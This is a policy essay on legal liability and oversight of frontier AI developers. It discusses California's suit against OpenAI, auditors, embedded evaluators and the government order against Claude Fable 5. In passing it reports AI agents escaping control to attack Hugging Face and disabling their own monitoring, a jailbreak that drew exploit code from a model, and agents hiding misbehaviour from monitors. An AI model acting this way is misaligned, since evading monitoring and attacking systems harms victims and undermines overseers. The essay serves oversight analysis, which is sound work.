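American courts would be unlikely to allow very large punitive damages for a near miss. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above about nine times the compensatory damages will be constitutional, although judges can consider the harm that might have happened. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages would usually be limited to about $90 million. A legislature could set large penalties instead, but that would require a new law.

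An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and it doesn't depend on what the company is worth. A judge could order the firm to take the $20 billion precaution, which would solve the problem that damages can't. But the judge must first know that the danger exists and then decide what counts as a safe sandbox or adequate monitoring. Ramakrishnan observes that many outside experts used to work for the big developers, may still own shares in them, and need their cooperation for access to models. An order against one developer also leaves its competitors free to carry on.

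### The states' cases against OpenAI

California is now seeking such an order. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Both legal theories suit an attack that came from internal testing and did little measurable damage.

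Bonta's main factual claim is that OpenAI promised the public strict control over its experiments while using an environment with known weaknesses to test models it knew were dangerous. He dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He agrees with sceptics such as Yann LeCun that poor engineering was the cause, but reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the danger to the public.

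The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the penalties would be $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 loss-of-control incidents as 80 violations, the bill would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

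which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts sometimes count every misleading message as a separate violation, so the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. Still, the court order probably matters more than the penalties.

OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published. A court may treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't have to. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs then had them.

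At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to people using ChatGPT. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, goes furthest and also names Sam Altman personally. Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists its ten counts, which include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Other states have not yet sued over the July attack, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 that has demanded answers from the company.

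If a court accepts Florida's claim that ChatGPT is a defective product, people injured by chatbots will find it easier to sue, but the ruling won't apply to models that a company hasn't released. A California victory on public nuisance would show that existing law can be applied to dangerous testing before it causes a disaster, which would weaken the case for a new statute. A victory on deception alone would show much less, because a company could still run equally dangerous tests if it promised less.

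Public nuisance is the harder claim to predict. Several California cities and counties used it to obtain a $305 million settlement from lead paint makers. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had applied the idea too broadly. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed particular companies rather than a right that everyone shares.

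The lead paint case also lasted from 2000 to 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but a final ruling on the models of July 2026 may come after everyone has stopped using them.

### When a warning becomes evidence

To prove negligence, a claimant usually has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, so a developer's own warning is useful evidence. The warning can also help justify punitive damages if it shows that the company knew of the danger and recklessly went ahead. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) imagine a lawyer reading Altman's and Amodei's warnings aloud to a jury. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write, and they expect companies' lawyers to push for less candor.

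General warnings can also help a claimant, and this is already happening in real cases. California Attorney General Bonta cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. In October OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had disabled their own monitoring, and in November it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone reports that Bonta used both the disclosure and the research against the company.

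Employees' warnings can also be used against a developer in court. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit over ChatGPT, cites a former safety leader's remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" as proof that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous.

Companies still have reasons to warn about dangers. A developer can tell a jury that its warnings show how seriously it took the danger, as VandeHei and Allen acknowledge, and this argument is more convincing if the developer also acted on the warnings. Silence is also risky, because failing to warn customers is a ground for product liability and hiding a serious risk from investors can break securities law. A company also cannot avoid liability for negligence by not knowing about a danger it should have discovered.

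The larger effect may be on what companies investigate. A developer that never tests for a danger has no alarming results for a lawyer to find. Ramakrishnan regards this as one of the worst features of liability, because everyone else relies on developers to find out what their models can do. The threat of lawsuits probably also affects specific disclosures more than general warnings. Two weeks after California sued, OpenAI's leaders were still warning publicly about superintelligence. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and that it publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control before admitting more than 80 to investigators.

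A legislature could reduce the penalty for disclosing accidents. In aviation, American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators can be frank. A legislature could also make concealment more expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that harms someone and hasn't disclosed the incident. Suppose disclosing an accident costs a company $100 million in damages, and a hidden accident has a one in four chance of coming to light. Disclosure would be cheaper on average only if damages for a hidden accident exceeded $400 million.

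### Liability and regulation together

Amodei wants regulation "in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but thinks it isn't enough by itself because the incentives are misaligned. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, also wants both regulation and liability, as does David Rubenstein in "The Myth of Inevitability", a November 2026 essay for the website Just Security.

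Amodei's position overlaps with Sacks's more than their public quarrel suggests. Sacks objects to an approval process that replaces product liability, and Amodei says complying with the rules he proposes shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Sacks has some reason to worry that Congress might grant that protection anyway. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over its safety. But Amodei wants courts to assign responsibility according to fault, which would be easier on Anthropic than the strict liability that Weil favours.

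The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about a danger than officials do, and when running courts costs less than inspecting everyone. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. If a chatbot gives one person dangerous medical advice, a court can deal with it because the conversation is on record and the developer can afford the damages. If a downloaded model helps someone start a pandemic, the victims may never identify the model, and no developer could compensate them.

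Frontier developers also know far more than officials, which by Shavell's reasoning favours liability even for the largest dangers. But if a company stands to lose only $9 billion from a disaster that causes $5 trillion in losses, liability gives it too little incentive to use what it knows to protect the public. Regulators would need access to the same knowledge, or to outside experts who had it.

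In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, and wants the law to give officials or independent experts the power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

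## How far does each form of oversight depend on the company's word?

Checking a developer's work before people get hurt requires facts about its models, most of which start out inside the company. Forms of oversight differ in how many of these facts an outsider can test, and in what happens when the company is wrong, silent or dishonest. The table begins with the forms that depend most on the company's word.

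| Form | Who checks the company's facts | Who decides what happens to the model | If the company is silent or dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody, unless the company invites them | The company | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out |
| Required disclosure | Readers, from what the company publishes | The company | Fines, if someone can prove a breach |
| Incident reports and whistleblowing | Officials, staff and victims | The company | An employee or a victim may report instead |
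| Independent audit | An auditor, whom the company usually picks and pays | The company | The auditor may notice and object |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | The company | They can look for themselves and publish within limits |
| Government testing | Officials, using a model the company supplies | The company, unless a law gives officials more power | Tests can contradict its claims about capability, but only for models it hands over |
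| Blocking authority | The agency, from any of these sources | The agency | The agency can refuse until it gets an answer |

Blocking authority comes last because the company no longer makes the final decision. But an agency with this authority still needs one of the other forms of oversight to get the facts it needs to decide which models to stop.

### Promises and published policies

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks for:

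1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some with the White House. Under the deadlines listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls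 by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A signatory that hires an auditor on 31 December, shows it one old model and never publishes the result has arguably kept its word. If it instead announced an audit that never took place, it might face a case for deceiving the public, but only if someone found out that there had been no audit. The Federal Trade Commission brings such cases, and its chairman helps lead the task force working on the accord, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

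State law turns some of these promises into duties. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 if a large developer fails to publish or follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that both laws make companies disclose what their models can do, but neither lets regulators halt a release or demand particular safeguards. A developer can therefore stay within the law by writing a lax framework and following it.

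The ban on false statements has a similar limit, because readers cannot tell whether a statement about a private test is true. METR could challenge Anthropic's description of how much AI was speeding up its research only because METR had also read the private version of the risk report.

### Reports after something goes wrong

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond. New York will allow 72 hours for incident reports. The European Union's voluntary code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

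SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only under the same narrow conditions as Anthropic's June framework. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a lawyer could have argued that OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. A company that monitors its agents badly, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, will discover and report fewer incidents. But California lets the public report incidents to the same office, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer.

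Whistleblowers can disclose information that managers would rather keep secret. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Anthropic has proposed a broader federal version that would cover contractors as well as employees and ban contracts that stop people from reporting. The agreements that OpenAI once pressed departing staff to sign show why such a ban could matter. But an employee usually sees only part of the company, and since California's emergency office can't test models, it might have to ask the company whether a worrying report was true.

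### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor can see evidence that the public can't, but one who depends on the company for work has a reason to report favorably on it. There is good evidence of this from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment that instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

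Anthropic's June framework similarly suggests assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a common industry fund, making them disclose any shares they own, and imposing waiting periods on people who change jobs. The White House accord leaves all of this to the companies. An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring the risk that a company will lose control of a model.

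Embedded evaluators can follow a question from one internal document to the next. Anthropic set out its terms for them in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

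An agreed scope matters because evaluators learn much more when they can choose what to look at. Suppose that 2% of a company's agent runs involve serious misbehaviour. An evaluator who picks 150 runs at random has this chance of seeing at least one bad one:

1 − 0.98^150 = 95%.

If the company picks the 150 runs, the evaluator may see none that show a problem. Random selection helps only if the company's records are complete, and OpenAI's first batch of records on the Hugging Face attack had gaps.

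Anthropic and OpenAI invited these evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. An evaluator who finds something alarming can warn the public, subject to redactions, but can't stop a training run. Amodei writes that the White House accord advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry. This somewhat overstates the accord, which calls for an auditor but doesn't guarantee that the auditor can work inside the company.

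### Government laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed), test models for their governments. A company supplies a model, and officials run their own experiments on it. Their results can largely replace the company's word about what that model can do. The officials learn much less about how the company uses its models internally, or whether it has a stronger one that it hasn't mentioned.

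Both bodies have relied on companies to cooperate. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could share models with the government up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Trump put off signing that draft after the industry objected, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land.

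Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and make companies restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to answer its questions or giving incomplete or misleading answers.

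The AI Act requires companies to reduce serious risks but, as Just Security notes, does not specify by how much or how to measure the reduction. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may put some accidents with internal models outside the Commission's authority.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks governments shouldn't use release as the main checkpoint. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so they will press for quick tests. A model can also cause harm before release if an insider misuses it or an adversary steals it. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Toner would prefer regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter. Her worry about leaks is reasonable, since unauthorised people reportedly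 gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict it.

### The removal of Claude Fable 5

On 10 June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Two days later the government stopped two of Anthropic's models.

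Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted organisations received Mythos. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards, that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also builds its own AI models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Axios reports that Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

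At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

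The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to a separate article in Just Security. As far as anyone knows, it had never used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

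According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One regulates military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, though the order covered foreigners from every country. The other lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

It is doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers, and never see the model's weights or code. The department's own earlier rules say that having potential access to a technology is not a release. The rules also don't treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can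 sometimes work out the original code from it. This weakens the argument officials could make that a foreign company might ask Fable enough questions to train a copy.

Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. A legal technology company challenged the order in federal court on 23 June.

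The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

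Anthropic makes a strong case that the jailbreak was minor. It tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. If that is right, the order took away an ability that anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic adds that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

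The government's side is much harder to assess, so the public relies on Anthropic for most of what it knows about the case against the company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other agencies had done no review and that the rules didn't require one.

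The episode does show that a warning can come from outside the developer. Amazon could test Fable because it was on sale, and Amazon didn't need Anthropic's permission to talk to officials. But Amazon had mixed motives because it was both an investor and a competitor, and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious its finding was. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc".

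It may also have left companies less free to refuse voluntary testing. A congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order.

### Distrust as a reason to inspect

Inspection is more useful when people don't trust the company. If they could rely on everything Anthropic said about its models, they could read its risk reports and wouldn't need inspectors. Someone who distrusts Amodei may see no reason to create an inspectorate on his word, but a warning can justify oversight that makes it unnecessary to trust whoever gave it.

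The argument doesn't even require anyone to believe the warning. Suppose a senator ignores everything AI companies say, but after reading about the Hugging Face attack she puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10%. A dangerous model would do $20 billion of harm, and blocking any model would cost the public $3 billion in lost benefits. (All these figures are invented.) With nothing more to go on, she should allow the release, because the expected harm is smaller than the cost of blocking:

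10% × $20 billion = $2 billion.

If she had a perfect test, she would block the model only if it was dangerous. Her expected loss would then be

10% × $3 billion = $0.3 billion.

The test is worth up to $1.7 billion to her. If it shows that the company exaggerated the danger, the model goes on sale and she has evidence about how reliable the company's warnings are.

The danger still has to be plausible. If the senator put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the same test would be worth only about $1.7 million, and she might reasonably spend the money on something else. But she can base her estimate on evidence from victims, independent researchers or government laboratories, so it need not depend on a company's reputation for honesty.

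Speed limits and caps on computing power need more support than this. Their drawbacks are about as great if the warning is false as if it is true, so a legislator who votes for one has to believe that the danger is probably real. It would make sense to inspect first and then use the findings to decide how far to slow the industry. Amodei would answer that AI may advance too fast to wait for those findings.

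A company can also ask for oversight but prefer a kind that still depends on its own word. A legislator who distrusts Anthropic should leave out the option in its June framework that would stop an agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The framework also says that a government agency should ideally be able to do the evaluators' whole job, which would make the public much less reliant on companies.

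### What inspectors still get from the company

Regulators can't escape the company entirely. They need its data, they often need its staff, and they may end up using its definitions.

The best-known failure of this kind was in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei holds up as a model, has long let employees of aircraft makers do part of its certification work. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. Congressional investigators also found that some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had failed to tell it about safety concerns. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

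The FAA had the power to refuse the 737 MAX a certificate, but it approved the plane because it didn't know enough about MCAS. It grounded the plane only after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so. An AI agency with the same power could make the same mistake if developers tested their own models and told it only the results.

After the crashes, Congress still let company employees act for the FAA, but a 2020 law gave the agency more control over who they were and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. An AI agency could borrow both rules. It could also choose its own samples, punish omissions as well as lies, and compare a developer's account with other people's. Cloud providers, for example, know how much computing power a customer uses, and chipmakers know who bought their chips. Just Security suggests making a developer's access to large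 amounts of computing power depend on a risk assessment before release. That would make it harder for a company to train a powerful model without telling anyone.

Dependence on a company's staff is a harder problem. As part of the settlement over Fable, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to provide computing power for their tests. CAISI would probably run better tests with this help, but its evaluators would be checking Anthropic's model on Anthropic's computers, alongside Anthropic's engineers. A government could reduce this dependence by buying its own computing power and paying its experts enough to keep them. Both would cost far less than a frontier training run.

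After a release, governments also depend on developers to enforce rules about how people use AI. The developer has the records needed to spot users who are planning a cyberattack, for example. Reddie argues that such rules turn companies into gatekeepers, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

Companies are also helping to write the definitions. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and so far it has four criteria:

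- how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

These criteria are sensible, and officials badly needed something like them in June. They would also have given Anthropic a good result. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak gave people nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so the jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that "you have to separate the referee from the team players". A regulator could still use the companies' scale as a draft, ask independent researchers to test it on past jailbreaks, and decide for itself what score would lead it to act.

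### When the regulator is the problem

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have stronger powers, since a bank can't refuse them entry and their agencies can order it to change how it operates. Silicon Valley Bank still collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. It had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors couldn't have known about them, because American law keeps such warnings confidential.

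AI oversight could easily become secretive. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Anthropic wants the same for federal ones. This is reasonable, since a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. But if officials receive an alarming report and do nothing, the public may not find out until someone gets hurt. The state can publish summaries that leave out the dangerous details, and SB 53 requires an annual one from 2027.

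The opposite fear is that officials will use their power too readily, or against the wrong company. Before the June order, the Defense Department had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Nobody has shown that the dispute over military uses led to the export controls, but it was hard for anyone outside the government to rule this out, because the order went to a single company in a private letter that didn't explain the concern in detail. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through such letters, without transparent rules that apply equally.

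Officials can favour a company as well as punish one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). At the signing of the safety accord, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he didn't say who might sit on it. If the president could appoint and dismiss its members as he liked, the board would worry both those who expect regulators to go easy on the industry and those who expect them to persecute parts of it.

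Even so, weak formal powers offered little protection in June. No law gave an agency clear authority to block a dangerous model, so officials stretched an export law. They acted within days of receiving a competitor's report and didn't have to publish their reasons. A statute could have required them to state the danger in writing, hear the company's reply and treat models of similar ability alike. The Commerce Department would have had trouble meeting that last requirement, since the other models Anthropic tested stayed on sale throughout.

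Anthropic's framework includes an emergency option that would let an agency restrict a model at once if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk. The restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under that rule, the government could still have taken Fable offline on the evening of 12 June, but it would then have had to show a judge what Amazon had found and explain why weaker models that could do the same thing were still available.

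## What evidence would settle the disagreement?

Evidence can help answer five questions in the dispute over developers' warnings. Each needs its own test because the answers are largely independent. In the table, "the developers' side" means everyone who believes the warnings and wants new oversight, including many people who don't work for a developer.

| Question | Test | Would move the developers' side | Would move the sceptics | Hard for either side to explain away |
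|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the capabilities real? | Outsiders repeat a company's claims before release | Outsiders fail, even with the company's help | Outsiders get the same results | Results on new tasks that both sides approved |
| Do they lead to severe harm? | Large uplift trials; incident rates | Expert advice doesn't help people finish, whether it comes from AI or a human | People with AI finish work that a control group can't | The same result in two trials, one run by each side |
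| Are company reports honest and complete? | Audits of internal records; sealed forecasts | Staff privately doubted the public warnings | Staff were privately as worried as their executives sounded | Dated internal messages and test results |
| Does existing law deter and compensate? | Speed and results of court cases | Courts order safer testing within months, and rivals copy it | Victims wait for years or get nothing | When companies changed their practices, and why |
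| Would the proposed oversight reduce risk at acceptable cost? | Comparison of models under lighter and heavier inspection | Costs rise and inspectors find nothing new | Inspectors cheaply find serious dangers that companies missed | A difference that recurs across companies |

### Testing capability and harm

Suppose a company says its unreleased model can break into a well-defended network. It could give an outside laboratory the model and a written prediction of its score. The laboratory would set new tasks, so that the model couldn't have learned the answers in training, and would publish the result whatever it was. If the model did badly, the company might blame the testers, since models often do much better with the right prompts and tools. The laboratory could then let the company's engineers run the model on the same tasks under supervision. If it still did badly, the claim would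 be hard to defend.

Harm is more difficult to test. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, described an ideal experiment in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Researchers would ask determined, fairly talented people with no relevant expertise to make and release a biological weapon, then see whether those with an AI model succeeded more often than those without one. Nobody can run that experiment, and the laboratory trials completed so far have been too small to settle the argument.

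A better trial would recruit people who were more likely to complete the task. If AI raised the completion rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 870 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If it raised the rate from 20% to 40%, they would need only about 160. Recruiting people with some university biology could make the trial much smaller and would cover a group that earlier laboratory trials left out.

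Karnofsky also suggests having a human expert stand in for a future AI by advising participants by chat. A trial could compare three groups: one with only the internet, one with AI and one with an expert. If the people with an expert did no better than the others, improved chatbots probably wouldn't help novices much either, and the developers' side should worry less. If the people with AI did as well as those with an expert, and both did far better than the internet-only group, sceptics could no longer argue that AI lacks the practical knowledge that matters.

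Both sides should write down beforehand what they would conclude from each result. Otherwise, whoever dislikes the result can decide afterwards that the tasks were too easy or that the wrong people took part. The sponsor should also give up any right to block publication.

Counts of real incidents need a denominator, such as hours of use. Suppose one company records 80 cases of agents escaping control in 40 million hours of use, and another records 10 cases in 1 million hours. The second company has fewer incidents but five times the rate. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of their computing work goes to internal models, measured for example in chip-hours. Evaluators could multiply that share by the company's total computing work to get a rough denominator.

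A company that watches its agents more closely will record more incidents. Evaluators could correct for this by staging incidents themselves. If they staged 50 and the company's monitors caught 40, the monitors probably catch about 80% of similar cases, so 80 recorded incidents would suggest a true total of around 100. Agents may hide real misbehaviour better than evaluators can imitate it, so the true total could be higher.

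### Testing what companies report

Anthropic used cryptographic hashes to prove when it had discovered certain software flaws, and a company could seal its forecasts in the same way. It would have to give an auditor a numbered list of the sealed forecasts and agree to reveal every one. Otherwise it could seal two opposite forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

The forecasts also have to be about precisely defined events. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, gives an example about a hypothetical OpenAI model called GPT-7. Forecasters would estimate the probability that, if OpenAI releases the model before June 2028 without certain safeguards, an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029. The incident would count only if access to GPT-7 contributed substantially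 to it.

Nobody can learn much about a forecaster from events that rare, so Abaluck would apply the same format to things that happen often, such as model releases and minor security incidents. A common way to grade the answers is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a company gave 90% to each of ten events and only six happened, it would score

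(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33.

It would have done better by admitting that it had no idea.

Anthropic has publicly forecast that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a more precise definition to make the forecast testable, and gave it about a 6% chance under that definition. The writer gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had included intermediate ones. Unless the two sides agree on a definition, both may claim in the spring that they were right.

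Auditors can compare a published risk report with internal records in two directions. Starting with statements in the report and looking for the evidence behind them tests whether the company told the truth. Starting with incidents in the records and looking for them in the report tests whether it left anything out. Suppose an auditor picks 60 serious incidents at random and finds all of them in the report. If the company had omitted 5% of its incidents, a sample that clean would occur only about 5% of the time:

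0.95^60 = 0.046.

### Testing the courts and the regulators

Researchers can record how long victims of AI wait for a judgment, what share of their losses they recover, and whether the company changes its practices. California's suit against OpenAI will be especially informative. If a judge soon ordered better containment and other developers adopted it before anyone sued them, the developers' side would have to concede that existing law can prevent some harm. If the case were still unresolved after OpenAI had retired the models, sceptics would lose their best example. Neither result would show how the courts would handle a disaster that no company could pay for.

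To find out whether oversight works, researchers need something to compare it with. Saeri and colleagues cite a precedent from climate policy, in which listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies after the country required them to report emissions. There are too few frontier developers for such a clean comparison, but a regulator could randomly assign models to ordinary or intensive inspection and count the serious faults found in each group. It would also have to count staff time, delayed releases and small developers that gave up.

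### Scoring two years of warnings

A company's warnings could be scored much like a weather forecaster's. The companies and figures in this example are invented.

1. Developers and sceptics agree on 20 dangerous abilities or behaviours, with a test and a pass mark for each. One might be completing a particular attack on a network without human help.
2. Each time a company finishes a model, including one it keeps to itself, it publishes a dated list of the dangers it expects the model to show.
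3. Embedded evaluators run all 20 tests and search the company's records for misbehaviour.
4. After two years and ten models, the evaluators have 200 results for each company.

A hit is a danger the company warned about and the evaluators found. A false alarm is a warning about a danger the evaluators didn't find, and a miss is a danger they found that the company didn't warn about.

| Company | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Warnings that were right | Dangers it warned about |
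|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 18 | 12 | 22 | 148 | 60% | 45% |
| Beta | 38 | 82 | 2 | 78 | 32% | 95% |
| Gamma | 10 | 0 | 30 | 160 | 100% | 25% |

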